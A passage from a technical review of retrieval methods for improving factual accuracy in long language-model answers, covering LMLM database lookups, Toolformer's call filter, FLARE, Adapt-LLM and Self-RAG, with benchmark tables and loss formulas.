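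A small model couldn't hold all of this in its weights. *KARLA* (2026), which presents a method for connecting language models to databases their users already have, cites an estimate that models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The largest LMLM has 382 million parameters, so by that estimate it could store about 764 million bits, or 14 bits per triple. Identifying one of the database's 16.2 million distinct values takes up to 24 bits. Common values such as "American" take far fewer, but the model would also have to remember which entity and relation each value belongs to.

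### One sentence from annotation to generation

Take the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769." After annotation, it contains a lookup, and the date appears twice.

| Part of the annotated sentence | Who supplies it when the model writes | Counts towards the loss |
|---|---|---|
| "Napoleon was born on" | The model | Yes |
| A marker that opens the lookup | The model | Yes |
| The query: "Napoleon", "Birth Date" | The model | Yes |
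| A marker that requests the value | The model | Yes |
| "August 15, 1769" as the returned value | The database | No |
| A marker that closes the lookup | The software | No |
| "August 15, 1769" as part of the sentence | The model | Yes |

Training uses the ordinary prediction loss with a mask:

loss = −Σ mₜ log p(token t | all preceding tokens)

The mask mₜ is 0 for returned values and the closing marker, and 1 for everything else. Training therefore never rewards the model for producing the date from memory. When the model predicts the date in the sentence, the returned value is already in its input, so it only has to copy the date.

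Learning to look up a fact could be easier than memorising it, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a model without lookups gives Napoleon's birth date a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.9 nats. An LMLM has to open a lookup (probability 0.5), name Napoleon (0.9), name the relation (0.6) and copy the date (0.95), for a combined probability of about 0.26 and a loss of 1.4 nats. Learning to do this also helps with other people's birth dates, whereas memorising 1769 helps only with Napoleon's.

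The model generates text until it produces the opening marker, then writes the entity and relation. The software inserts the closest value and the closing marker, and the model continues the sentence.

In the experiments, the 382-million-parameter LMLM had a lower loss than a matching model without lookups, with a perplexity of 6.3 against 7.7 on unseen Wikipedia text. With perfect queries and retrieval, its perplexity would have been 5.2. For the 6.3 result, the LMLM wrote its own queries, but Zhao and colleagues forced it to make them at the positions the annotating model had chosen. The test therefore doesn't show whether the LMLM can identify when to look up a fact.

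### Results on biographies

Zhao and colleagues also had their models write 100 of the FActScore biographies, each up to 256 tokens long, and used ChatGPT to check the claims against Wikipedia. They compared each LMLM with a standard model of the same size, trained on the same Wikipedia text without lookups.

| Architecture and size | FActScore, standard model | FActScore, LMLM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 10.7 | 20.6 |
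| Llama 2, 176 million | 10.1 | 30.6 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 14.4 | 23.9 |
| Llama 2, 382 million | 14.0 | 31.9 |

These gains on long text are large and much clearer than any of RETRO's. They didn't come from writing less, since the largest LMLM made 33.7 claims per biography and its standard counterpart made 32.4. Still, Wikipedia supported fewer than a third of the LMLM's claims.

The main comparison is with Llama 2 7B, which scored 34.0 with about eighteen times as many parameters as the largest LMLM. This comparison favors the LMLM because the Llama model was trained on much more than Wikipedia and wasn't trained to follow instructions, so it didn't always write a biography. When prompted about the footballer Ko Itakura, it began a story about a swordsman. A model trained only on Wikipedia is more likely to continue such a prompt with something like a Wikipedia article.

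Zhao and colleagues also raised the opening marker's score during generation, multiplying its odds against any other token by about 148. This makes the model look things up far more often. The results show what an LMLM can do when its developers push it to use the database, but not that it has learned when to do so.

Frequent lookups don't prevent every error. In its biography of Itakura, the 176-million-parameter LMLM looked up his position and birth date and copied both. It then began a sentence with "On", which should be followed by a date, but looked up the club he had joined. The database returned "Kawasaki Frontale", and the model wrote "July 30, 2015", a date the lookup hadn't supplied. A long answer gives the model many chances to look up the wrong fact, and it also contains claims for which the model makes no lookup.

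The database and the scorer both draw on Wikipedia, so a claim copied correctly from the database is very likely to pass the check. The standard models trained on the same articles and could in principle have memorised them, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair. But the scores measure how well a model reproduces Wikipedia, not how it would perform on a subject without a clean source to extract triples from.

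The comparison also changes several things at once. The LMLM has lookups in training, lookups at answer time and a masked loss, while the standard model has none of these. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain would remain if a standard model received the same facts when it answers.

### LMLM against passages in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues compared an LMLM with ordinary retrieval, in which the software puts the four best-matching Wikipedia passages before the prompt. They report that the LMLM scored higher on FActScore (23.9 against 20.1) but lower on T-REx (58.7 against 75.8). T-REx tests whether the model can fill in the missing word in a short statement, such as a person's occupation.

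The baseline in this comparison is OpenAI's original GPT-2, not the matched model that Zhao and colleagues trained on Wikipedia. They label it "Standard", the name they use elsewhere for the matched model, but its scores are those of the original GPT-2, and they confirm in their appendix that they used the original for retrieval. The table below compares the two baselines. All four rows use the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture.

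| Model | FActScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 | 15.2 | 28.4 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 with passages | 20.1 | 75.8 |
| Matched model trained on Wikipedia | 14.4 | 44.9 |
| LMLM | 23.9 | 58.7 |

Passages raised GPT-2's FActScore by 4.9 points, and the LMLM method raised the matched model's score by 9.5. On T-REx, passages added 47.4 points and the LMLM method added 13.8. Zhao and colleagues note that many T-REx statements may appear word for word in Wikipedia, which would make the test unusually easy for a model given passages.

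GPT-2 is a weak choice for testing retrieval on long text. OpenAI released it in 2019 without training it to follow instructions or use retrieved passages. The system also retrieved 100-word passages only once, using the original prompt. Zhao and colleagues say that small models are easily distracted by irrelevant passages, and they expect larger instruction-tuned models to do better. The 3.8-point lead on biographies is therefore weak evidence that an LMLM would beat a capable model with passages in its prompt.

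### What doesn't fit in a triple

A biography is full of dates, places, jobs and relatives, which make good triples, but explanations don't fit that format well. For example, a database could store that the Third Succession Act restored Mary I to the line of succession, but one entry can't explain why Parliament had removed her or why Henry VIII changed his mind. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that passages are better for questions that need longer or less structured text.

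*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, replaced triples with short spans of ordinary text. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro marked the facts in a small set of documents and wrote a question for each fact, and two smaller models learned to do the same for the whole corpus. In the Napoleon sentence, the span would be the date and the question something like "When was Napoleon born?"

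This model doesn't write its query in words. When it reaches a fact, it produces a marker, and the system uses the model's hidden state at that point (the list of numbers the network has computed from the text so far) as the query. Training pulls this hidden state f towards q, the hidden state at the end of the matching question, and away from those of other questions:

contrastive loss = −log [exp(f · q / τ) / Σ exp(f · q′ / τ)]

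The sum runs over all the questions q′ in the batch, and τ controls how strongly the loss favours the best match. A symmetric term compares each question with all the facts. Feldman and colleagues average the two terms, multiply the result by 0.25 and add it to the masked prediction loss. The database indexes each span by the hidden state at its marker, so a query finds spans that answer similar questions.

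They trained models with 135 million and 360 million parameters and rebuilt the older triple-based LMLM at the same sizes. They gave the free-text models a Wikipedia database of about 240 million spans.

| Size and training text | FActScore, standard | FActScore, triples | FActScore, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million, Wikipedia | 10.4 | 23.1 | 35.0 |
| 360 million, Wikipedia | 10.0 | 22.9 | 34.2 |
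| 360 million, 90 billion tokens of web text | 11.9 | not tested | 33.3 |

Free text clearly beat triples. The rebuilt triple version gained 12.9 points at 360 million parameters, while the original gained 17.9 at a similar size, so the benefit seems to vary with the architecture and set-up. Neither a larger model nor thirty times as much training text improved the biographies further, but the extra text raised accuracy on TriviaQA's short questions from 31.4% to 36.9%.

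Retrieval may be the main limit on the system's accuracy. On PopQA, a set of short questions about obscure subjects, most of the model's errors came from retrieving the wrong fact, and very few came from misusing the right one. Forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores on short questions by up to 9.3 points, so the model also fails to look things up when it should.

Feldman and colleagues point out that their 360-million-parameter model scored higher on SimpleQA Verified than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger commercial model from 2025. That benchmark is meant to measure how well a model answers from memory, but theirs had a database. The result is strong evidence that looking things up helps, but it provides little evidence on whether training a model to do so beats giving a larger model a search tool. They also compared their method with ordinary retrieval and concluded that the two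 complement each other.

They also built a database of 2.2 billion spans from web text. It greatly lowered perplexity on web documents, where the Wikipedia database had performed badly. This is the most ambitious test so far of a database that covers more than Wikipedia, but it again measured only prediction loss.

*Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) uses larger models, adding memory modules to frozen models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, but tests them on short factual questions. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) also separates rare knowledge from common knowledge. No one has yet used either the triple-based or the free-text method to pretrain a model with even a billion parameters, so it is hard to say what either would add to a system that people use.

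### How much to leave out of the weights

An LMLM keeps as many specific facts as possible out of its weights. Results from Singh and colleagues, whose models had no retrieval in pretraining, give some reason to doubt that facts need to be separated from the weights so strictly. As described earlier, retrieving text still helped when the model had already been trained on it, so a developer can train on a document and also put it in the datastore.

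They fitted a formula for how much retrieval lowers the loss on the right answer:

gain = C × (N / 10⁹)^(−δ) × (D / 10N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR / 10⁹)

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of pretraining tokens and R the number of tokens in the datastore. Singh and colleagues fitted the constants C, δ, ζ and η separately for each benchmark. On Natural Questions, δ is about 0.60, so a model with a tenth as many parameters gains about four times as much from the same datastore, if both were pretrained on the same number of tokens per parameter. The logarithm represents the diminishing returns from larger datastores described earlier.

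Larger models gained more when the measure was accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which reversed the effect of size on five of the six tests. The reversal appears as soon as the measure compares the right answer with the wrong ones. Passages probably make several of the options more plausible to a small model, so the right answer becomes more likely without becoming the most likely. A model writing a biography also has to give the right date a higher probability than other dates, so accuracy is probably the more relevant measure for long answers.

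The formula also suggests when retrieval can replace training. Once a model had been trained on about five tokens per parameter, adding a token to the datastore typically helped as much as several more tokens of pretraining. Before that point, retrieval was a poor substitute, presumably because the model hadn't learned enough language to use what it retrieved. This comparison is in tokens, not computation. For the 30-million-parameter model, embedding its largest datastore (0.6 billion tokens) took about twelve times as much computation as training the model, while for the 3-billion-parameter model, embedding 20 billion tokens took only about a quarter as much as training.

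One clear advantage of the strict division is control over which facts the model can use. Zhao and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 fictional authors, by deleting the database entries for 5% of the data. Afterwards, a statistical test couldn't distinguish the model from one that had never seen those facts, and its other answers were no worse. Methods that remove facts by retraining the weights tended to damage related knowledge.

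The disadvantage is that when a lookup fails, an LMLM has less memorised knowledge to fall back on than an ordinary model given poor passages, though what the ordinary model has memorised may be right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues consider the LMLM's reliance on lookups a strength, because software can detect a failed lookup but not a false memory. In their biography test, however, the system replaced failed lookups with the word "unknown" and let the model continue, and they hadn't trained the model to handle that word.

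## Learning when to search from prediction loss

Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o choose where their model should search, but they didn't test whether each search helped. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a test that needs only a handful of example calls for each tool, without a stronger model or human labels. A search counts as useful if its result makes the next few words of an existing text easier to predict. A model trained only on searches that pass this test should learn to search where it helps.

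Learning when to search from prediction loss could work well for long answers because they mix facts the model has memorised with facts it hasn't, and labelling every point where a search would help is too much work for people.

### How Toolformer makes its own training data

Toolformer starts from GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6.7 billion parameters, and a large sample of ordinary web pages. It can call five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a search engine for Wikipedia and a question-answering system. The data for each tool come from the same procedure:

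1. **Sample positions.** GPT-J reads a prompt with a few examples of annotated text, followed by a web page. The software looks for places where GPT-J gives a probability above 5% to the marker that opens a call, and keeps up to five of them.
2. **Sample calls.** GPT-J writes up to five calls at each position, such as the question "What is the approximate length of the Nile?"
3. **Execute them.** The software runs every call and records the result.
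4. **Compare losses.** The software measures how well GPT-J predicts the text after each position, with and without the result.
5. **Filter.** A call stays only if its result lowers the loss by at least a threshold τ, which is 1.0 by default.
6. **Fine-tune.** The software inserts the remaining calls and their results into the pages, and GPT-J trains on them with the ordinary prediction loss.

After training, calls work much like an LMLM's lookups. When the model generates a call, the software runs it and inserts the result.

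The comparison in step 4 uses a weighted loss. For a call at position i, with some extra text z in front of the page,

L(z) = −Σ wₜ log p(token i+t | z, all earlier tokens of the page)

The weights wₜ are 0.33, 0.27, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07 for the next five tokens and zero after that. The two losses are

L⁺ = L(the call and its result)

L⁻ = the smaller of L(nothing) and L(the call without its result)

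and a call passes if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ.

L⁻ includes the call without its result because GPT-J generates calls with the whole page in its input, so a query can reveal the words that come next. For example, a search for "Massachusetts Medical Society" placed just before that name would make the name easier to predict, whatever the search returned. L⁻ uses the smaller loss, so the call gets credit only for what its result adds.

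### What the filter keeps

Suppose a call comes just before a two-token name, and its result makes both tokens much more probable but doesn't affect the three tokens after them.

| Token after the call | Weight | Probability without the result | Probability with the result | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Second | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Third to fifth | 0.40 in total | unchanged | unchanged | 0 |
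| Total | | | | 1.51 |

This call passes a threshold of 1.0. If the result had helped only with the first token, the reduction in loss would have been 0.92 and the call would have failed. Even raising that token's probability to 1 would have left the reduction just below the threshold. A call that helps only with a one-token fact can therefore pass only if GPT-J gave that token a probability below about 5%.

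Because of the weights, the call also has to come right before the fact. A result that helps predict only the fifth token after the call would have to make that token about three million times more probable to pass. Schick and colleagues chose the weights so that calls would appear close to where their results are useful. But a passage that could inform the next three paragraphs of a biography is credited only for its effect on the first five tokens.

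The filter removes most calls. Schick and colleagues had 207,241 examples with Wikipedia searches at a threshold of 0.5, 60,974 at 1.0, and 13,944 at 2.0.

High scores usually went to useful calls. A search about a war memorial scored 5.49 because it returned a passage naming Sir Richard Assheton, whom the page was about to mention. The question about the Nile scored 2.08. But a result can lower the loss without being informative. On a page with the headline "Catch this fast train to success!", a search for "Fast train success" returned a passage about a 1971 single by the band April Wine. The passage was no use for the rest of the page, yet it lowered the loss by 0.92, as much as the one-token fact in the example above. A useful translation scored only 0.70, so no threshold can keep all the useful calls and remove all the useless ones. Schick and colleagues argue that a little noise in the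 data can help, because the model learns not to follow every result blindly.

The filter also rewards agreement with the web page, even when the page is wrong. If a page gives a false length for the Nile, a result that repeats the error is likely to pass and a correct one is likely to fail. REALM's training signal has the same weakness.

### Toolformer's results with calls

On T-REx, which tests whether a model can complete short statements with a missing fact, Toolformer scored 53.5. A control model fine-tuned on the same web pages without API calls scored 33.2, and GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 39.8.

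Much of this 20-point gain comes from the question-answering tool, which Toolformer used for almost every item. Schick and colleagues had disabled Wikipedia search for this test because the statements come from Wikipedia. The question-answering tool was the largest version of Atlas, a model that is bigger than GPT-J, was trained with retrieval, and returns short answers that Toolformer can copy.

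Toolformer gained less when it had to read passages. In a test on ordinary questions, Schick and colleagues disabled the question-answering system, and the model used Wikipedia search almost every time. It scored 17.7 on Natural Questions, compared with 12.2 for the control, and 48.8 on TriviaQA, compared with 45.6. GPT-3 did better on both without any tools. They attributed this to a simple search engine that often returned poor matches and to Toolformer's inability to reword a failed query. A model writing a long answer usually has to work from passages too, so these smaller gains are probably the better guide to how much search would help it.

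### Whether it calls tools where it needs them

In these tests, Schick and colleagues encouraged the model to use its tools by having it start a call whenever the opening marker was among the ten most probable next tokens. They also tried stricter rules on T-REx.

| When the model starts a call | Items with a call | Score on those items | Score on the other items | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
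| Never | 0% | – | 34.9 | 34.9 |
| Marker is the most probable token | 40.3% | 53.0 | 44.3 | 47.8 |
| Marker is in the top three | 82.8% | 58.0 | 29.0 | 52.9 |
| Marker is in the top ten | 98.1% | 54.0 | 22.5 | 53.5 |

The second row, which is ordinary greedy decoding, provides evidence that the model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't, an ability researchers call self-knowledge. The model scored 44.3 on the items where it made no call, compared with 34.9 on all items with calls disabled, so it tended to make calls on items it would otherwise have got wrong. On the items where it made calls, it scored 53.0, and these figures imply it would have scored only about 21 without them. Nobody had labelled any text as hard for GPT-J, so it must have learned much of this from the loss filter.

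This calibration disappears when the model is pushed to make more calls. Under the top-ten rule, it scored only 22.5 on the few items it still answered without a call, but its overall score was the highest of the four. On the items that greedy decoding had left without a call, making calls seems to have raised the score from 44 to roughly 54. The model could answer those items better unaided than it could the others, but a call would still have helped with many of them.

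The same problem was worse on WebQuestions, another set of short questions. The model made calls on 8.5% of questions and scored 19.3 under greedy decoding, but made a call on every question and scored 26.3 under the top-ten rule. In Toolformer's experiments, calling almost every time worked better than relying on the timing the model had learned. The LMLM also had to be pushed to query its database.

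### Obstacles to using Toolformer for long answers

Schick and colleagues didn't test Toolformer on long answers. On T-REx, they checked only whether the right word was among the model's first five words, and on the question sets, among its first twenty.

Toolformer also allowed at most one call per input, so that the model couldn't get stuck making calls without writing anything. A biography with thirty claims would therefore get one search. Raising the limit wouldn't teach the model to use the result of one call in another, because the procedure samples every call independently and the training data contain no examples of this. For example, to say which club a footballer plays for now, the model might need to get the date from the calendar and put it into a question.

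Whether the model made a call often depended on the exact wording of its input. The method also ignores how much time or computation a call takes, so a search that helps a little counts the same whether it finishes in a millisecond or several seconds.

### Searching when the next sentence looks uncertain

A model may need more help from search as a long answer goes on. *FActScore* found that precision fell towards the end of biographies, and *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) attributes such declines mainly to "facts exhaustion", in which the model runs out of things it knows, rather than to earlier errors leading to new ones. A single search at the start, based only on the question, may not cover the details the model reaches later.

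FLARE, which Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, introduced, searches during writing and needs no training. It works one sentence at a time:

1. The model drafts the next sentence without retrieved passages.
2. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, the draft stays.
3. If any token falls below θ, the system turns the draft into a query and retrieves passages, and the model writes the sentence again with the passages in its input.

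FLARE never searches when θ is 0 and searches for every sentence when θ is 1. Because the query comes from a draft of what the model is about to write, FLARE avoids RETRO's problem of retrieving passages about the previous topic. The draft may be wrong, though, and searching for a false sentence, such as "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania," may return misleading passages. FLARE therefore either removes the low-probability words from the query or has another model write a question about them, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

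Token probability is an imperfect sign of missing knowledge. A token can have a low probability because the sentence could be phrased in several good ways, and a model can give a false date a high probability. Longer sentences are also more likely to trigger a search. If each token's probability had an independent 3% chance of falling below θ, more than half of 25-token sentences would trigger a search.

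Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. 2WikiMultihopQA contains questions that require facts from two articles, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a short answer. ASQA requires long answers to ambiguous questions, and the score used here counts how many of the expected short answers appear in them. A second version of ASQA adds a hint about the ambiguity. WikiAsp requires a summary of a topic, scored by an automatic measure of factual consistency.

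| Test | No retrieval | One search at the start | Search at every sentence, using the previous one | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.2 | 39.4 | 39.0 | 51.0 |
| ASQA | 33.8 | 40.0 | 39.9 | 41.3 |
| ASQA with a hint | 40.1 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 46.2 |
| WikiAsp | 47.1 | 52.4 | 52.6 | 53.4 |

FLARE beat a single search by almost 12 points on the test with short final answers, but by only 1 to 3 points on long text. Each test used at most 500 examples, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. On ELI5, a set of open-ended questions that require detailed explanations, neither FLARE nor a single search did significantly better than no retrieval.

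Most of the improvement on long text seems to come from better queries rather than better timing. In a separate comparison on ASQA with hints, Jiang and colleagues tested a system that searched at every sentence. It scored 42.5 when the query was the previous sentence and 45.9 when the query was a draft of the next one. The full version of FLARE, which searches only when the draft looks uncertain, scored 46.2. Selective searching also reduced the number of searches. Searching for 40% to 80% of sentences usually worked well, but on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell when the system searched for more than half of them.

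Jiang and colleagues also prompted the model to write its own search calls in Toolformer's style. This scored 42.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA, well below FLARE's 51.0. At the time, a few examples in a prompt weren't enough to make a capable model search well, which is an argument for training it to. Developers have since trained many models to use search tools, so the argument may not apply to current ones.

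### Learning from closed-book failures

Another way to get labels is to ask the model questions and see which ones it gets wrong. Labruna, Campos and Azkune (2024), in *When to Retrieve*, did this with Llama 2 7B and called the result Adapt-LLM. Each question came with a correct answer and a relevant passage. If the model answered correctly without the passage, they trained it to answer directly. If it answered wrongly, they created two training examples, one that taught it to respond with a special token requesting a passage and another that taught it to answer with the passage in its input.

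A wrong answer shows that the model needs help, though a search might not provide it. Toolformer's filter instead uses a lower loss as evidence that a search result helped, but the model might have written the fact correctly without it.

Labruna and colleagues trained the model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on PopQA. The model requested a passage for 84% of the questions and answered 38.2% of all questions correctly, compared with 36.6% for a version trained to use a passage every time. When the two were trained on Natural Questions instead, they scored 36.8% and 35.9%.

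The SQuAD-trained model made sensible decisions about when to request a passage. When it answered directly, it was right 63% of the time, while the version that always used a passage was right on 58% of the same questions. On the questions where the SQuAD-trained model requested a passage, a version trained without passages was right only 10% of the time. But the model rarely answered without requesting a passage, so good decisions could add little to the overall score.

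Search quality affected accuracy far more than search timing did. When Labruna and colleagues tested the model on SQuAD questions, it answered 89% correctly with the correct passage and 22% with the retriever's top passage. That gap is 67 points, while better timing gained 1.6 points.

Applying this method to long answers would also require labels for individual claims. A developer would have to find each false claim and work out where the model should have searched before writing it.

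### Whether selective search beats always searching

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk et al., 2025) later compared 35 ways of deciding when to retrieve, using Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six short-answer datasets. On four of the six, FLARE did worse than searching once for every question. It also searched more, averaging between 1.4 and 4.1 searches per question.

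Simpler methods did at least as well on single-fact questions. One of them has the model answer without passages and measures the entropy of its prediction at each token:

entropy = −Σ p(token) log p(token)

The sum runs over every possible next token, and entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many of them. A small classifier then uses the average or maximum entropy to decide whether to search. On TriviaQA, the best method of this kind reached 66.2% accuracy while searching for only 28% of questions, compared with 61.0% for always searching and 63.6% for never searching. Passages were making Llama's answers worse on this dataset, so skipping them could improve accuracy. On four of the other five datasets, the best of these methods beat always searching by a point or less, and it searched for nearly every question. Moskvoretskii and colleagues picked the best method separately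 for each dataset, so these figures slightly overstate performance.

The case for learned timing is stronger when a model reasons at length. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studies models such as DeepSeek-R1, which can write more than 10,000 tokens before answering. The system divides the reasoning into steps averaging 127 tokens and gives each an uncertainty score based on the model's stated confidence, how well the datastore covers the names mentioned, and whether alternative continuations agree. A small separate network uses the score to decide whether to search, and learns from a reward equal to the answer's accuracy minus a penalty for searching.

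On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require two to four facts, this system reached an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the right answer) of 71.2 with 1.8 searches per question. A system that searched at fixed intervals reached 65.4 with 3.4 searches. The first system also learned to write better queries, so timing may not explain the whole difference. The score measures only the short final answers, not the claims made in the long reasoning before them.

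*Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) aims to reduce the wait for search results. It trains a small predictor to trigger searches during writing. The system then waits for a few more tokens of context before a separate small model writes the query. The query is broader when the predictor is less confident.

Current models often search when searching can't help. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath et al., 2026) gave nine models up to ten searches per question. Half of the questions had no answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, the models correctly declined to answer about 54% of the time without search and 48% with it. More than half of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, and the other eight fell by about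 2.5 points on average. OpenAI's o4-mini stopped improving after about seven searches, though its costs kept rising. A long answer can easily reach details that no source records, such as an obscure person's date of birth. A model that keeps searching for such a detail may be more likely to write something false than to leave it out.

For longer answers, the closest evidence is about which passages to supply, not when to search. In *Rethinking the Necessity of Adaptive Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to read ten retrieved passages and keep only the useful ones, or none. They then gave the passages it kept to seven other models, one of which they tested both with and without extended reasoning. The table gives the average score over three tests, ASQA, ELI5 and QAMPARI (which asks for lists of answers).

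| Model writing the answer | No passages | All ten passages | Selected passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 12.6 | 18.0 | 20.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 18.3 | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4o | 34.5 | 35.3 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 21.9 | 34.2 | 32.8 |

Selection raised the score of Alpaca, the weakest model, by about two points. It made little difference to GPT-4o and lowered the score of Qwen3 with reasoning. Feng and colleagues conclude that selection protects weak models from irrelevant text and benefits strong models mainly by making the input shorter and cheaper.

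ELI5 is an exception, because the model did best without passages in five of the eight set-ups. GPT-4o scored 27.3 without passages, 23.7 with all ten and 24.0 with the selected ones. The selector could have rejected every passage but evidently kept many that didn't help, probably because it had learned to pick passages relevant to the question, whether or not they improved the answer. Toolformer's filter comes closer to testing whether the added text helps, at least for the next five tokens. The ELI5 score measures how many of a reference answer's claims appear in the output and doesn't penalise false claims, so the passages could have reduced GPT-4o's coverage while raising its factual precision.

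## Training a model to critique passages and its own sentences

Toolformer's filter checks whether a search result helps predict the next few words of an existing web page, not whether the sentences the model later writes agree with what it found. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained a single model to make this second check as well. Before each sentence, the model decides whether to retrieve passages. If it does, it judges whether each passage is relevant, writes a sentence from it, and judges whether the passage supports the sentence. It expresses each judgement as a reflection token, a special token added to its vocabulary, so it learns to judge and to write by predicting the next token.

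Asai and colleagues objected that ordinary retrieval supplies a fixed number of passages whether or not the prompt calls for any, and that a model not trained to follow passages can write sentences the passages don't support.

### The four judgements

| Token type | What the model judges | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Whether the next sentence needs evidence, given the prompt and the text so far | Yes, no, or continue with the passage it already has |
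| Relevance | Whether a passage helps with the prompt | Relevant or irrelevant |
| Support | Whether the passage backs the new sentence | Full, partial or none |
| Usefulness | Whether the answer is a helpful response to the prompt | 5 (best) to 1 |

Full support means the passage backs every statement in the sentence that needs checking. The lowest value covers both sentences whose claims the passage doesn't address and sentences it contradicts. These judgements are coarser than FActScore's, because a sentence with one unsupported claim out of four gets the same "partial" label as a sentence with three unsupported claims out of four.

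Asai and colleagues define usefulness as how helpful and informative an answer seems, whether or not it is factual, so a fluent false answer can score 5.

### How the labels get into the training data

Labelling every sentence by hand would be expensive, so Asai and colleagues passed the judgements down from a stronger model:

1. GPT-4 labelled a sample of prompts and answers, with separate instructions for each token type. This produced between 3,831 labels (for usefulness) and 19,317 (for relevance).
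2. A copy of Llama 2 7B trained on these labels and became the critic, a model whose only job is to predict reflection tokens.
3. The critic annotated 145,619 prompts and answers. About 63% came from general instruction data, such as conversations with chatbots, and the rest from sets that depend more on facts, such as Natural Questions, FEVER and ASQA.
4. The generator, the model that would write the answers, trained on the annotated text. Asai and colleagues built one version on Llama 2 7B and another on Llama 2 13B.

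In the third step, the critic goes through an existing answer sentence by sentence, without changing its wording, and decides whether each sentence needs evidence. If one does, the software retrieves passages and the critic judges their relevance and support. The software inserts a relevant passage that at least partly supports the sentence, choosing the one the retriever ranked highest if several qualify. If none qualifies, it inserts one of the retrieved passages at random, labelled as irrelevant or as giving no support.

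For example, one prompt in the training data asks for the two types of computer memory. The answer begins by defining primary memory, and the critic marked the definition as fully supported by the passage placed before it. The software inserted a second passage before the next sentence, which states that primary memory is fast but loses its data when the power goes off. The critic marked that sentence as only partially supported by the second passage.

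The generator therefore also trains on unsupported sentences. It learns both to write them and to label them as unsupported, so the software has to use the labels to avoid such sentences when the generator answers.

Training uses the ordinary prediction loss on the answer and the reflection tokens. It masks out retrieved passages, as LMLM training masks out returned values. The passages are often several times longer than the sentence that follows, so without the mask, much of the training would teach the model to reproduce them.

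The model will probably also see more irrelevant passages when it writes than it did in training. To annotate a training answer, the software searches with the prompt and the whole finished answer, but the model can search only with the prompt and the previous sentence as it writes.

### Why this costs less than reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning could teach similar behaviour. In its common form, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the model keeps writing new answers during training, a separate reward model scores them, and the scores determine how the model's weights change. Developers therefore have to run both models throughout training.

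Self-RAG's critic labels each answer once, before the generator starts training, after which the developers no longer need it. The generator then trains by ordinary fine-tuning, which took three passes over the data on four A100 GPUs. The project's web page, *Self-RAG*, describes this approach as more stable and less memory-intensive than PPO.

In the cheaper method, the critic labelled answers that people and other models had written, so the generator never trained on judgements of its own sentences, which may contain different kinds of mistakes. Training also teaches the generator only to predict the critic's labels for a given answer, and never rewards it for writing a better-supported one.

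### How the model chooses each sentence

When Self-RAG answers a prompt, it repeats these steps for each sentence:

1. The software looks at the probabilities the model gives to retrieving and not retrieving. It searches if p(yes) / [p(yes) + p(no)] is above a threshold δ.
2. The retriever returns several passages, five by default and ten for biographies.
3. The model reads each passage separately. For each one, it produces a relevance token, a candidate sentence, and tokens for support and usefulness.
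4. The software scores the candidates and keeps the two best versions of the answer so far. At the end, it returns the better one.

If the model doesn't retrieve, it writes the next sentence as an ordinary language model would.

For most tests, Asai and colleagues set δ to 0.2, so the model retrieved even when it gave "no" almost four times the probability of "yes". They set it to 0 for ASQA, which requires citations. As with Toolformer and the LMLM, the developers made the model search more often than it would have on its own.

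With the default weights, the score for a candidate sentence is

score = p(sentence | prompt, passage, text so far) + 1.0 × relevance + 1.0 × support + 0.5 × usefulness

The three judgements enter as numbers calculated from the probabilities of the reflection tokens:

- relevance = p(relevant) / [p(relevant) + p(irrelevant)]
- support = [p(full) + 0.5 × p(partial)] / [p(full) + p(partial) + p(none)]
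- usefulness = [p(5) + 0.5 × p(4) − 0.5 × p(2) − p(1)] / [p(1) + p(2) + p(3) + p(4) + p(5)]

These definitions come from the paper's appendix. The main text describes a simpler score that counts only the best value of each type. In the appendix's version, partial support counts half as much as full support, and a low usefulness rating can subtract from the total. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.4 to full support, 0.4 to partial support and 0.2 to no support, the support score is 0.6.

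Suppose the model has written one candidate from passage A and another from passage B, with these made-up scores:

| | Text probability | Relevance | Support | Usefulness | Total | Total with support weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.30 | 2.00 |
| Passage B | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.35 | 1.90 |

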